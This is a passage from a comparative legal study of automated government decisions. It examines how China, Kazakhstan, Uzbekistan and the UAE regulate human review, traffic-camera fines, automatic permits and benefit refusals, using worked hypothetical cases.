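The target provides little information about decisions on benefits. Nextgov's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) describes the hours as time that GSA's own staff spend on rote tasks. By June the agency claimed to have found about 900,000 hours. According to FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use as It Touts 900,000 Hours*, automation accounted for only about 400,000. The rest came from employees reporting processes that the agency could improve or drop, which can save time without automating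 decisions about anyone's case.

Washington Technology's *GSA publishes ‘Elimination, Optimization and Automation’ playbook for government agencies* (2026) reports that GSA now offers its approach to the rest of the government. The approach may therefore spread to agencies whose work affects the public more directly.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that he wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges and the agency to monitor them continuously. He was talking about agents doing IT work, not about food aid claims. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying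 AI to giving a child a gun, in that the adult remains responsible.

The same shortage would affect a benefit office even if nobody wanted to end human review. Suppose 50 caseworkers review 10,000 proposed terminations a month. Over 20 eight-hour working days, they have 48 minutes for each file. If 20 caseworkers leave and the caseload stays the same, the rest have about 29 minutes for each file, and less if the program flags more families. Throughout, the office could truthfully report that a trained official with authority to change the result reviews every case.

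## China: assistance by AI, instant approvals and automatic fines

China, like the United States, has no general statute on automated government decisions. Wang Xixin, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, writes that no national legislation defines the term. Separate rules cover personal data, camera-based fines, the courts, and the use of large AI models in government offices. The rules for courts and AI models give software an assisting role. But police systems issue small traffic fines, and some cities' systems grant permits, without an official deciding each case.

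### The right to refuse an automated decision

Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions must keep the process transparent and the results fair. If such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by automated means. China Justice Observer's *Personal Information Protection Law of China (2021)* contains the bilingual text.

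Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions in principle, whereas Article 24 leaves it to the person to object. A Chinese authority could therefore automate every case and involve officials only when someone objects. Article 24 also does not require a separate law to authorise the automation, although Article 34 limits state organs to the powers and procedures set out in laws and administrative regulations.

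Suppose a city's software ends a man's disability allowance. Under Article 24, he could ask why and refuse a purely automated decision. The article does not say who must then decide, how soon, or whether he keeps his allowance in the meantime. It also does not say how closely the official must look at his case, so a nominal review might satisfy it.

Article 73 of the law defines automated decision-making as using a computer program to analyse and evaluate things such as a person's habits, interests, or economic, health or credit status, and to make decisions, although Wang writes that the law leaves the term undefined. A program that checks the man's income and health clearly fits this definition. A traffic camera is harder to classify, because it records one act at one junction and does not evaluate anyone's habits. The list is open-ended, so a court could decide either way.

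The law applies to state organs, and Article 24 does not exempt them. But they may process data without telling the person if the law requires secrecy or if telling her would hinder their duties. The right to see and copy one's data has the same exceptions, so she may never know to ask for an explanation. An authority must assess the impact on individuals before making automated decisions and keep the report for at least three years, but the law does not require it to publish the report.

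### A traffic fine, from the camera to the payment

The rules on camera fines are more detailed. Suppose a driver crosses a solid line to let an ambulance pass, a camera photographs her car, and the fine is 100 yuan (about €12). Article 41 of the Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, governs the use of that photograph. The text is in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Penalty Law of China (2021)*.

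Before using the camera, the police must put it through a legal and a technical review. The camera must meet the relevant standards and stand in a reasonable place with a clear sign, and the police must publish its location.

The photograph itself must be authentic, clear, complete and accurate. The police must check that it meets these requirements, and they may not use an unchecked record as evidence. Article 41 does not require a person to do the checking, but Yu Lingyun, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in *交警非现场执法的规范构建* (2021) that the traffic police's procedural rules do. Yu writes that the police have hired civilians to help because there are so many records and so few officers. He expects software to take over the checking once it is accurate enough.

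If one of these helpers checks 3,000 photographs in an eight-hour day, they have less than ten seconds for each photograph. That is enough time to read a number plate, but the helper may well miss an ambulance at the edge of the frame.

The police must then promptly tell the driver what they believe she did, and make it easy for her to look up the record and respond. Under traffic rules revised in 2020, she can see the record on the day it enters the system, and the police must notify her within five days, for example by app, text message or post. Before they fine her, they must tell her the proposed penalty, the reasons and legal basis for it, and her right to defend herself. They must check any evidence she offers and may not increase the fine because she objected. If they skip the notice or refuse to hear her, they may not impose the fine, unless she has explicitly waived her right to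 respond.

Yu describes apps and websites that handle warnings and fines of up to 200 yuan. The driver confirms the violation and pays, and the system produces a numbered decision with the police's electronic seal. If she disputes the facts or the proposed penalty, she can stop the process, and the case goes to an officer. Larger fines and licence suspensions go through the ordinary procedure, in which people decide.

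Somebody has looked at the photograph, but nobody has considered whether to fine this driver. According to Yu, the platform has no option for reducing or waiving a penalty, although the law exempts people who can prove that they were not at fault, as well as minor violations that people correct promptly and that do no harm. The driver can benefit from these exemptions only if she stops using the platform and asks for an officer, which many people would pay 100 yuan to avoid.

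Yu replies to critics that officers at the roadside have hardly any discretion either. Official penalty scales set an amount for each violation, so an officer enters the code and selects the corresponding fine. Yu's point about the amount is fair, but an officer at the roadside would have seen the ambulance before deciding whether to impose a fine.

Under the traffic law, drivers who park illegally are not fined if they move their car after a spoken warning. A camera gives no such warning, and courts have accepted a roadside sign as a substitute. Yu thinks this weakens the protection for drivers. He proposes that the system text the driver as soon as it photographs the car, so that the driver can move it. A formal notice would follow once a person has checked the record.

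Article 41 also leaves a gap, because it covers the collection of evidence by camera but not the automatic penalty that follows. Li Qing points this out in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, an article on the legal basis for automated administration. The traffic police introduced both practices on their own initiative, and the rules confirmed them after they had spread.

### What drivers can win in court

A fined driver can sue or ask for administrative reconsideration, an appeal within the government. Yu collected court rulings on camera fines, all from before Article 41 took effect. Courts usually cancelled a fine if the photographs did not clearly show the violation, but tolerated smaller flaws such as a missing device number. Drivers also argued that they had been avoiding an emergency or an obstacle in the road. Yu reports that the police and courts examine such excuses seriously but very rarely accept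 them.

Timing is another obstacle, because a court will generally turn the driver away if she sues over the camera record before she is fined. The court regards the record as a preparatory step that does not yet affect her rights. She can object to the police, who must review the record and reply. Some drivers pay only because they believe they must do so to get a decision they can sue over, or because their car is due for its annual inspection. An appeal court in Nanyang held that a man who had paid could still challenge his fine.

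Courts and reconsideration bodies have disagreed about fines that no officer has signed. Officers do not normally sign decisions that the platform produces, although the penalty law required a signature or personal seal both before and after its 2021 revision. One reconsideration body cancelled an unsigned fine, and one court found the omission unlawful. Another court called it a minor procedural defect, and a third accepted an electronic seal. Yu considers the authority's seal and a serial number sufficient, but wants the legislature to settle the matter. The seal identifies the authority that the driver can sue, but it does not show that anyone considered her excuse.

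In a Shanghai case, judges who could not evaluate the technology themselves asked whether the authority had properly studied and tested the system before using it, whether the system had an obvious fault in logic or science that the authority could not explain, and whether it had since led to large numbers of objections. This test is workable for judges without technical training. Robodebt's income averaging might have failed on the second question, since a few payslips could expose the fault. The third question works less well for small fines, because a system can be wrong about thousands of people who each decide that 100 yuan is not worth disputing.

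### Permits without an official

Chinese cities also automate favourable decisions. In 2018 Shenzhen introduced "instant approval" (*miaopi*) for new graduates who wanted to register as residents of the city, and it later extended the method to other permits and benefits. The system compares the application with government databases and approves it if the details match, without an official considering the case.

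A graduate with a recognised degree and no conflicting records gains little from having an official confirm both. If her university has misspelt her name, however, the outcome depends on how the system handles the mismatch. If it sends her application to an official, the software can grant permits but never refuse them. If the website rejects the form, she has in effect been refused without anyone deciding her case, and she may have no document to challenge.

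Li proposes that software should replace an official in granting a benefit only with the applicant's consent, and in imposing a burden only with fresh authorisation from the law that created the power to impose it. On this view, Shenzhen may offer instant approval to anyone who chooses it, but the traffic police would need more than Article 41 for their automatic fines.

That division seems sensible, but the graduate has little choice if the machine takes a minute, the counter takes six weeks and an employer wants proof of residence by Friday.

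### The assisting role in courts and offices

The Supreme People's Court set stricter rules for judges in its December 2022 opinion on the use of AI in the courts, which allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases in their place. Judges may use AI output only for reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. The opinion applies only to courts, so benefit offices and traffic police do not have to follow it.

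In October 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) for government offices. The guidelines list 13 main uses, such as answering the public's questions, filling in forms, drafting documents and warning of disasters. In law enforcement, a model may write up case reports, find the relevant law and similar cases, and recommend how to handle a case. The guidelines require departments to keep large models in a "supportive" role and define the limits of their use.

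This wording suggests that an official makes the decision, but the safeguards are looser. A department that uses a model to serve the public must have a procedure for reviewing the content. The suggested measures include manual review, real-time risk controls and checking one model's answer against others, so a department could apparently choose the automatic checks instead of manual review. That would be reasonable for a question about opening hours, but a person relying on advice about a benefit deadline could lose money if the models all made the same mistake.

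The guidelines also make those who process data, train models and use them responsible for safety and security. That helps an investigator find out which office failed, but it is different from naming an official who must answer for refusing a particular claim. The guidelines give models a supportive role, but they also encourage departments to explore AI agents, which do more than advise.

### Assistants that may become decision-makers

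Local governments had started using large models before the guidelines appeared. The *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* by CAICT, a state-run think tank, lists more than 50 models that provincial and local governments had deployed. In December 2025, CAICT and Peking University published *政务智能体发展研究报告*, a study of AI agents in government. It describes their use as at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little deployment at scale.

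One of its examples is an assistant in Guangzhou's Huangpu district that covers over 2,000 public services from 37 departments. The reported 95% accuracy refers to recognising what a person wants, which is easier than giving the right answer. In Shenzhen's Longgang district, civil servants can build their own agents on a shared platform.

None of these figures shows how many decisions the software makes. Most of the uses CAICT describes are still advice and preparation, such as explaining a procedure, filling in a form or checking that an application is complete. But CAICT says agents may decide automatically within clear business rules, legal limits and the authority given to them, and it expects them to develop into "virtual civil servants".

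This is hard to reconcile with a purely supportive role unless the rules leave the agent nothing to judge. An agent that rejects an application because a required document is missing may only be applying a rule. But deciding whether a blurred hospital letter counts as the required document takes judgement, and the applicant might want an official to make that decision.

The Shenzhen government's list of planned AI uses, *政务领域人工智能应用场景清单*, includes a tool to help staff check medical bills in work-injury claims. It would read the invoices and pick out treatments that seem unrelated to the injury. If a warehouse worker claimed for an injured knee and for back pain caused by limping, the tool might mark the back treatment as unrelated. An official would still decide, but the mark could strongly influence the decision. The stated aims are faster checking and fewer losses to the insurance fund,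 which give the official a reason to accept the mark and less reason to call the doctor.

The same list includes a service for about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes and their representatives. It would give legal advice around the clock, show similar cases and draft suggestions for arbitration. For the authorities, it would monitor risky cases and supervise hearings. The government could thus monitor a dispute through a system related to the one that helps the employee prepare her claim.

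In another list, *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第四批）*, the Shenzhen government seeks AI tools for 50 government uses. One is an assistant that would guide people from their first question through to the application, and the city wants more than 90% of its answers to be accurate. An assistant that just met this target would still get almost one answer in ten wrong. Most of these errors might be harmless, but someone wrongly told that she does not qualify may never apply, and then there is no refusal for an official to review.

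### To whom the official answers

A rule that keeps a human responsible can protect the citizen, because a person with authority has to listen to her and can change the result. It can also serve the hierarchy, because a superior always has someone to blame. Chinese law contains both ideas, in different places.

The Administrative Penalty Law mostly protects the citizen. If the police do not check the photograph, they cannot use it as evidence, and if they refuse to hear the driver, they may not fine her. She can rely on both rules in court, whatever the officer's superiors think.

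The guidelines tend to favour control by higher levels of government. County governments should in principle use the models of the level above them rather than build their own. Departments must avoid wasteful projects and protect the government's credibility. Much of this is sensible, and a county with little technical expertise may well get a better model this way. But the document describes itself as an orientation and a basic reference for government departments, so it gives a claimant little to rely on in court.

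Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company can face a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover for a serious breach. If a state organ fails in its duties, its superior or a data protection department orders it to correct the failure and disciplines the officials responsible. Discipline can help citizens if it makes officials more careful. But it can also make officials reluctant to override the software, because they have to explain themselves if they reject a correct warning but can blame the software if they follow a wrong one.

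Under Article 50, individuals can themselves sue a data processor that rejects a request to exercise their rights, and the law also applies to state organs. The man who lost his disability allowance could ask the city for an explanation and sue if it refused. It is less clear what he would gain by objecting to the automated decision if the city replied that an official had now confirmed it.

Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, finds that China lacks explicit mechanisms for contesting AI decisions. This is true of special procedures for AI, but a driver can challenge an automatic fine in the same way as any other fine. The lack of a special procedure matters more when AI only assists an official. The guidelines require on-screen risk warnings and labels on the model's output, but when an official uses the model, only the official sees them.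 The injured warehouse worker could contest the insurance office's refusal, but might never learn that a model had first marked his back treatment as unrelated.

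## Central Asia: Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan

Four of Kazakhstan's national laws affect automated government decisions: a law on AI, the personal data law, a Digital Code and the law on public services. All four are new or have changed since November 2025. The strictest rule, in the personal data law, bans automated processing that changes a person's rights. But the ban does not apply where another law provides for such processing, and the public services law now lets software issue and sign results without an official. Uzbekistan adopted a shorter rule in January 2026, and its scope is still unclear.

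### Three levels of autonomy

Kazakhstan's law *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since January 2026, sorts AI systems by how independently they make decisions. Article 17(2) sets out three levels of independence, illustrated in the table with a benefit claim.

| Level of autonomy | What the system does | What a person does | A benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Produces recommendations, forecasts or options | Always makes the final choice | The model suggests a refusal and a caseworker decides |
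| Medium | Makes decisions | Can correct or cancel them | The system refuses, and the office can reverse the refusal |
| High | Makes decisions | Cannot correct or cancel them, because this is excluded or technically impossible | The system refuses, and nobody can reverse the refusal |

Only the low level reserves the final choice to a person. It corresponds roughly to decision support.

The medium level apparently covers both supervision and review on request, because a person can still correct the decision in either case. A fully automated refusal of a benefit would therefore normally count as medium autonomy.

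Few systems in ordinary administration fall into the high level, because an official or a court can cancel most refusals. A few decisions, however, quickly become irreversible. If a dispatch system sends the only free ambulance to one of two callers, a supervisor can redirect it for the first few minutes, but after that the correction comes too late for the other caller. Article 17 does not specify how long people must be able to correct a decision for the system to stay in the medium level.

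An earlier draft of the law would have banned fully autonomous systems. The final version does not list highly autonomous systems as prohibited and leaves the rules for them to other laws. Until parliament passes those rules, a ministry could argue that it may use such a system because nothing forbids it. An opponent could answer that the ministry has to wait because the law calls for special rules.

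The change may matter little for benefit claimants. If the draft meant to ban systems whose decisions nobody can cancel, the ban would not have applied to an automatic refusal that the office can reverse. The final law also sets no separate duties for the low and medium levels. If a ministry stops using a model to advise caseworkers and lets it refuse claims by itself, the system moves up a level, but the AI law imposes no new duties on the ministry as a result.

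### Risk without a breakdown

The AI law also sorts systems by risk. Owners must keep documentation that reflects how far the system affects people's safety and rights. They must also identify known and foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and update this analysis at least once a year.

The risk class depends on what would happen if the system were disrupted or stopped. A system is high-risk if this could cause an emergency or have significant negative consequences for, among other things, the economy, infrastructure, users or people's lives. This test fits a benefits system badly, though it is sensible for a power grid. Suppose a program wrongly refuses benefits to 2,000 families a month and never goes offline. If it stopped, staff would process the claims by hand, probably more slowly and perhaps more accurately. On a narrow reading, the program therefore poses a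 modest risk, even though it harms people while running normally, as Robodebt did.

A regulator could read "disruption" to include faulty results, which would bring the program closer to the high-risk class. But the owner classifies the system, and a ministry has little reason to choose the stricter reading for its own software.

Outside checks are also limited. Government agencies publish lists of trusted high-risk systems in their fields. An owner must have a system audited to get it on a list, but the AI law does not require an audit otherwise. For AI systems, the auditor also examines the quality and lawful use of the training data and looks for prohibited functions.

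Kazakhstan's AI law bans systems that assess and classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or by known, assumed or predicted personal characteristics. Read literally, this could cover a fraud risk model like the Dutch one. The ban exempts cases that other laws provide for, so a tax office that wanted such a model would probably ask parliament for a clause permitting it.

### Whether a citizen is a "user"

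The AI law gives its rights to "users", a term that may not cover people judged by a ministry's system. Article 7(2) gives "the user, in relation to whom decisions are made" the right to learn how the automated processing works, what its consequences are, whether they can object, and how to protect their rights. But Article 1(7) defines the user as the person who uses the system to perform a function or task.

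Suppose a caseworker uses a model to assess a widower's claim for a survivor's benefit. She is the user because she is performing a task with the system, but the decision is about him. On a literal reading, Article 7(2) gives neither of them any rights, because he does not use the system and it makes no decision about her.

His position improves if he applies online and the model assesses the claim as he submits it, because he is then arguably using the system for the task of claiming a benefit. He is not using a system if another model is run on old files and flags him for a new investigation.

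A court could avoid this result by reading "user" in Article 7(2) to mean the person affected, whatever Article 1(7) provides. It could reason that parliament cannot have meant to create a right that hardly anyone holds. This is probably the better reading, since Article 7 is about transparency and caseworkers seldom need to know how to protect their rights against the software they use.

It works less well for Article 16, which lets users ask the system's owner to explain results that affect their rights and to disclose the data behind a decision. Both rights depend partly on the user agreement. The widower has never seen one, and the ministry may have written its agreement for staff. Article 16 also lets users refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires it. He could use that right to avoid a chatbot, but it is hard to see how he could use it against a model that reads his file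 without his knowledge.

The AI law refers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data to the data law, which narrows the gap. The data law protects the "subject", the person the data are about, and the widower clearly qualifies.

### The ban in the data law

Kazakhstan's *On amendments and additions to some legislative acts* (2025), which accompanied the AI law, added Article 19-1 to the personal data law. The article prohibits automated processing that creates, changes or ends a person's rights or legitimate interests, unless the person has consented or a law provides for the processing.

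The ban covers favourable decisions as well as adverse ones, since a right also arises when a program grants a benefit. It also covers software that only follows fixed rules. The data law defines automated processing as processing by an information system without the participation of the organisation that holds or handles the data, or of a third party. A spreadsheet formula could meet that definition. The AI law, by contrast, defines an AI model as a program that can adapt and learn from experience, so a simple calculation like Robodebt's income averaging would probably not qualify.

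The same definition makes the ban easy to avoid, because processing no longer counts as automated once a person takes part in it. The November text does not specify how much that person must do, so an authority could claim that an official who only clicked "confirm" on a list of refusals had participated.

The law on this point may have changed. Morgan Lewis' *Republic of Kazakhstan Data Protection Law* (2026), a law firm's note from July, reports that new definitions, including one of automated processing, were due in August 2026. The note describes the restriction as a prohibition on decisions based solely on automated processing. An official's click might be enough to take a decision outside that prohibition if the new definition keeps the earlier wording, but it should not be enough if the definition depends on what the official contributed to the outcome.

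As under the GDPR, consent means little when someone needs the benefit. Kazakhstan's data law lists what a request for consent must include, such as the organisation's name, the data it will collect and whether it may pass them on. The list does not include a statement that a program will make the decision, although Article 19-1 separately requires the organisation to explain how the processing works and its possible consequences. Under the public services law, an office must refuse a service if the applicant does not let it access the restricted personal data it needs. This consent is separate from consent to an automated decision, but a portal could easily ask for both on one screen.

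The organisation must let the person object to the processing, consider the objection within three working days and tell her the result. The article does not require a human to consider the objection, and it does not suspend the decision in the meantime. A program could check the objection against the same data, find no discrepancy and reject it on the second day. The person could then appeal under other laws.

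### Results without an official

Government offices mostly need the second exception, which covers processing that a law provides for. Kazakhstan's *On public and socially responsible services* (2013), which parliament amended several times in 2026, provides much of this legal basis. The law defines a public service as a state function that gives people a tangible or intangible benefit, such as a permit, a certificate or a payment, so fines fall largely outside it.

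Under Article 21(7), when an office automates decisions in an electronic service, the digital system generates the result without the office taking part. Another article defines a fully digitalised service as one provided without paper or the office's staff. Staff still take part in a partly digitalised service.

The software can also sign the result electronically without the office's participation (automated signing), provided that it has obtained all the necessary data and confirmations from digital systems. Central government bodies must move services to digital formats, including automated signing, once the digitalisation authority approves.

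Unlike Germany's general rule, none of these provisions excludes discretionary decisions, but the condition about data limits automation in practice. A program can issue a certificate of address from the population register, because the register contains all the necessary information. It cannot easily decide whether a workshop is safe enough for a permit unless an inspector has visited and entered a finding. The inspector has then judged the most important fact, and the software only turns that judgement into a permit or a refusal.

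It is less certain how much of this counts as processing that a law provides for. A ministry would argue that Article 21(7) is enough, since it describes automated decisions in electronic services generally. A claimant could reply that the article only covers what happens once decisions are automated, so another law must still authorise automation for her benefit. If the ministry is right, two government bodies decide whether to automate a service, and parliament does not consider each service separately.

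The law also encourages "proactive" services, in which the state contacts people before they apply. For example, when the civil register records a birth, a system could text the mother to ask whether she wants the child allowance and start paying it when she agrees. Some laws may let the state skip the request for agreement, but it must still tell her about the service. The mother avoids a trip to an office with a newborn, and the system reaches parents who would not have known they could apply.

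These services depend on a mobile number registered on the government portal. A mother without one may get no message, and since nobody has refused her anything, there is no decision for an official to review. She can still apply in the ordinary way if she learns the allowance exists. Kazakhstan also uses a "social wallet", a digital system through which people hear about state support, register for it and receive it, although the government can designate other platforms for this.

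### A refusal while the applicant is in hospital

Under the express terms of Kazakhstan's public services law, an office that refuses a service must give reasons but does not hold a hearing with the applicant first, so the applicant can respond only after the refusal. In China, by contrast, the traffic police must hear a driver's defence before fining her, and in the United States a welfare recipient can demand a hearing before her payments stop.

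Other parts of the law make hasty refusals less likely. If an application contains a mistake or lacks a document, the office must usually pause its deadline and give the applicant time to fix the problem. This extra time may not exceed the normal deadline for the service. An office may not ask people for documents that it can get from government systems, and the law's principles rule out refusals on purely formal grounds.

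Suppose a man applies online for a disability payment, and the office has five working days to decide. The system finds an inconsistency in his application and gives him another five working days to correct it. He is in hospital for three weeks and does not see the message. When the deadline passes, the law requires the office to refuse.

The same law addresses this by allowing an office to suspend a service, at the applicant's request or on its own initiative, if he is in hospital for longer than the service takes. Suspension is optional, so somebody has to decide on it. An official who telephoned the applicant might learn from his wife that he was in hospital. A fully digitalised service has no such official, so he depends on the programmers having connected it to hospital records, or on requesting the suspension himself while he is ill.

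The applicant can apply again once he has corrected the mistake, but he may lose several weeks of payments, depending on the rules for the benefit. Letting the software approve claims by itself and sending proposed refusals to an official would avoid much of this, but the law does not require it.

### Ways to reach a person

Article 21(7) lets someone who disagrees with an automated result ask for a review in which the office takes part. The rule just before it lets the system produce the result without the office. Kazakhstan's Digital Code (Kazakhstan, 2026), in force since July 2026, gives people subject to fully automated decisions a similar right in more general terms.

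Article 5 of the Code requires automated decisions that affect human rights to be transparent and non-discriminatory, and to leave people some possibility of control. One English translation uses "user" for the person who has this control. Kazakhstan's *Observance of human rights, freedoms and legitimate interests in the digital environment* (2026), another translation of the article, uses "subject of the digital environment". Neither translation mentions review by a person.

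Article 43 provides for human review. It defines a fully automated decision as one made without human involvement in assessing the circumstances or approving the result. People subject to such a decision can learn that the authority used an algorithmic system and ask which main factors and criteria influenced it. If the decision has legal consequences or can affect their rights, they can also request a review involving an authorised specialist.

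The explanation need not reveal algorithms, source code or protected secrets. A family could learn that the system refused them because their recorded income was above the limit. A journalist checking whether the program calculated everyone's income correctly would need more than this, but could not use Article 43 to get the code. The journalist in Trelleborg used Swedish law to get the code of the program there.

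Article 43 has two weaknesses. First, all three rights apply only "in the cases and in the manner" set by other laws, like the one on public services. For a decision outside those services, such as an automatic fine, a person would need to find the right in another law. Second, nominal review is again a problem. If an official approves a result without assessing the circumstances, the authority can argue that the decision was not fully automated, and the person may lose the right to a real review.

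The table compares the main routes for a person whose application for a public service a system has refused.

| Route | Time limit | Whether a human must take part |
|---|---|---|
| Objection under the data law | Three working days | Not specified |
| Review under the public services law | None in the article on automated results | Yes, since the office has to take part |
| Review under the Digital Code | Set by other legislation | Yes, an authorised specialist |
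| Complaint to the office | Five working days, with up to ten more if it needs further checks or information | Not specified |

The person can also go to court. None of the review provisions specifies how much training or time the reviewer needs, whether the reviewer may be the person who configured the system, or whether payments continue during the review.

### When the register is wrong

A review may help least when the mistake is in a government database. The Digital Code creates national registers of reference data, which government bodies treat as a single source of reliable information. If a register holds a fact, an agency must take it from there and cannot ask the person for a document. This spares people a lot of paperwork, but one wrong entry can affect every service that uses the register.

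Suppose a family with three children applies for an allowance that requires three, but the register lists only two because a clerk entered the youngest under the wrong parent. The program applies the rule correctly and refuses. The mother asks for a review, and an official opens the register, counts two children and confirms the refusal. Both decisions follow the law, even though the family meets the requirement.

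The mother has a better chance if she goes to the office that keeps the record. Under Kazakhstan's data law, the holder of personal data must correct them within one working day when documents confirm the right information. With a birth certificate, she could in theory have the entry corrected and apply again the next day.

First she has to find out which entry is wrong. A refusal would help her do this if it mentioned two registered children, but not if the only reason given was "does not meet the requirements". The right to learn the key factors behind a decision is therefore probably more useful to her than the review itself. The reviewing official could also save her a good deal of trouble by contacting the register's staff, but no provision on review expressly requires this.

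### The signature and the responsibility

Kazakhstan's Digital Code treats a signature that a system adds with its own certificate as the signature of the system's owner, so a refusal signed by a ministry's program counts as signed by the ministry. This avoids the dispute in China, where courts have disagreed about automatic fines that no officer signed.

The Digital Code allows automated signing only for similar documents that do not express an intention to create, change or end civil rights and obligations. A certificate confirming someone's address clearly qualifies because it only states a fact, but a contract to lease public land would not. A benefit award is harder to classify because it creates a right to money, though lawyers may regard this as a right under public law rather than a civil right. The public services law has no such limit in its definition of automated signing. If a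 court found a conflict, the Digital Code would prevail because Kazakhstan gave it priority over other laws on the digital environment.

It can be unclear who is liable for a mistaken refusal even when it is known who signed it. Suppose a supplier codes the income limit as 150,000 tenge when the law sets it at 170,000. The ministry runs the program, which refuses 4,000 families with incomes between the two figures. A regional caseworker reviews one of the refusals and misses the error.

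Kazakhstan's AI law suggests that the ministry is mainly responsible, because the owner or holder of a system must ensure that its results comply with legislation. But everyone involved in creating and operating the system, which could include the supplier and the caseworker, is also responsible according to their role. Owners, holders and users must keep the system under continuous control to the extent that their role requires. The law refers to the Civil Code for compensation.

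The law does not specify how much a caseworker has to check. She probably never saw the code, and could hardly have compared it with the statute. It seems unfair to blame her for the 4,000 refusals, but she may be the easiest person to identify, since her name is on the one file that somebody reviewed. The families have a better claim against the ministry, which could have found the mistake by testing a few cases with incomes of 160,000 tenge before it started using the program.

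### Who supervises the ministries

Morgan Lewis reports that Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development is currently responsible for protecting personal data. As its name suggests, the ministry also promotes the technology. If it is also the digitalisation authority, it approves the automation of a service and must later judge whether that service breaks the data law. Even if it does both jobs conscientiously, a claimant would have reason to prefer a regulator that had not approved the system.

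A separate authority checks the quality of public services. It can inspect offices, monitor their digital systems and follow up complaints. An office qualifies for a scheduled inspection if it has provided more than 1,000 services in six months, a number that a popular automated service could reach in a morning. Scheduled inspections may take place at most once a year and last up to 20 working days.

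These inspections could find some faults in automated systems, such as refusals without reasons or missed deadlines. They could in principle also find a wrong income limit, since an office that applies one breaks the rules of its own service. But Kazakhstan's public services law does not require inspectors to test the software, and an inspector who reads 50 files may miss a fault that affects only families within a narrow range of incomes. When the authority upholds a complaint, it sends the office proposals for restoring the person's rights and checks whether the office has dealt with the complaint. The other 3,999 families in the example would benefit only if the authority realised that their cases had the same cause.

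### Uzbekistan and its neighbours

Uzbekistan's Law ORQ-1115, from January 2026, restricts decisions that rely solely on AI. Press accounts differ on whether it covers every decision with legal consequences or only decisions that affect people's rights.

The wider version could take up far more of officials' time. Suppose a system handles driving licences and proposes 10,000 renewals and 300 refusals. Each renewal has legal consequences, so under the wider version an official would have to take part in all 10,300 decisions. At five minutes each, that would take about 858 hours. Under the narrower version, the agency could argue that a renewal harms nobody's rights and give its officials only the refusals, which would take 25 hours. Officials would then spend their time on the decisions where a mistake does most harm, provided that agencies do not also claim that some refusals leave people's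 rights unaffected.

It is also unclear whether ordinary software with fixed rules counts as AI under the law. Renewing a licence mostly means checking a date, a medical certificate and a list of banned drivers. If only systems that learn from data count as AI, the agency could automate all 10,300 decisions with fixed-rule software, and neither version would require an official. Kazakhstan's data law avoids this problem, but its exceptions are so wide that drivers there might not be better off.

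Third, it is unclear what an official must do for a decision no longer to rest *solely* on AI. The law is less than a year old, and no known court ruling or penalty answers these questions. To be safe, an Uzbek agency could have officials read the file before every refusal and record why they agreed with the system.

Elsewhere in Central Asia, Kyrgyzstan has its own Digital Code, but it is unclear whether it gives someone refused by an automated government system the right to have a person review the case. There is no known comparable rule in Tajikistan or Turkmenistan, but their general laws on administrative procedure or personal data may offer some protection.

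## The United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom: wider automation

Kazakhstan's data law bans automated decisions unless another law permits them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom are more open about wanting wider automation. The UAE has set a target for AI agents in government, and the UK has changed its data protection law so that most fully automated decisions no longer need special permission.

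### Half of the federal government in two years

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a plan to move 50% of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The agents are for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency, WAM. In the same speech he called AI an "executive partner to support decisions", which sounds more like helping officials decide. He did not say in the announcement which description applies to which service.

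The government says it is automating to cut costs, raise productivity and speed up services. WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) reports a speech by Mohammad Al Gergawi, the cabinet affairs minister who runs the project. He wants 80,000 trained federal employees to do the work of 800,000, and complex decisions to be made ten times faster. He also says AI frees people rather than replacing them. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the new system, so a minister who keeps officials in a process for good reasons may have to explain the delay.

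The target covers federal bodies, which handle matters such as passports, residence permits and work permits. In May the Cabinet approved a first list of services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026) gives these four categories but does not name the individual services.

The first federal agents, launched two days later, work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. The customer service agent, for example, finds information for the employee who answers the customer.

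### The role left to officials

The UAE's official line on human control is "Human leads, AI enables", which ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) attributes to Huda Al Hashimi, the official in charge of strategy. A design guide for federal services, published in August, requires an AI agent to explain the steps to the customer and get her approval before it acts. The agent must also pass exceptional cases to a competent employee, along with the details of the request, so that the customer does not have to start again (Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026)).

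A customer's approval does not check an automated decision the way an official's does. Suppose a mother asks an automated agent to renew her daughter's residence permit, checks the details and agrees to send the application. If the agent then refuses it because two records of the father's salary disagree, her earlier approval is no check on that refusal. She needs the agent to treat the conflict as an exceptional case, or an official to review it when she objects.

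In October the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, described firmer limits at a conference in Dubai. He said officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% were suitable for some use of AI. The government was not considering AI for the other 30% because the risk of a mistake was too high. He also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*.

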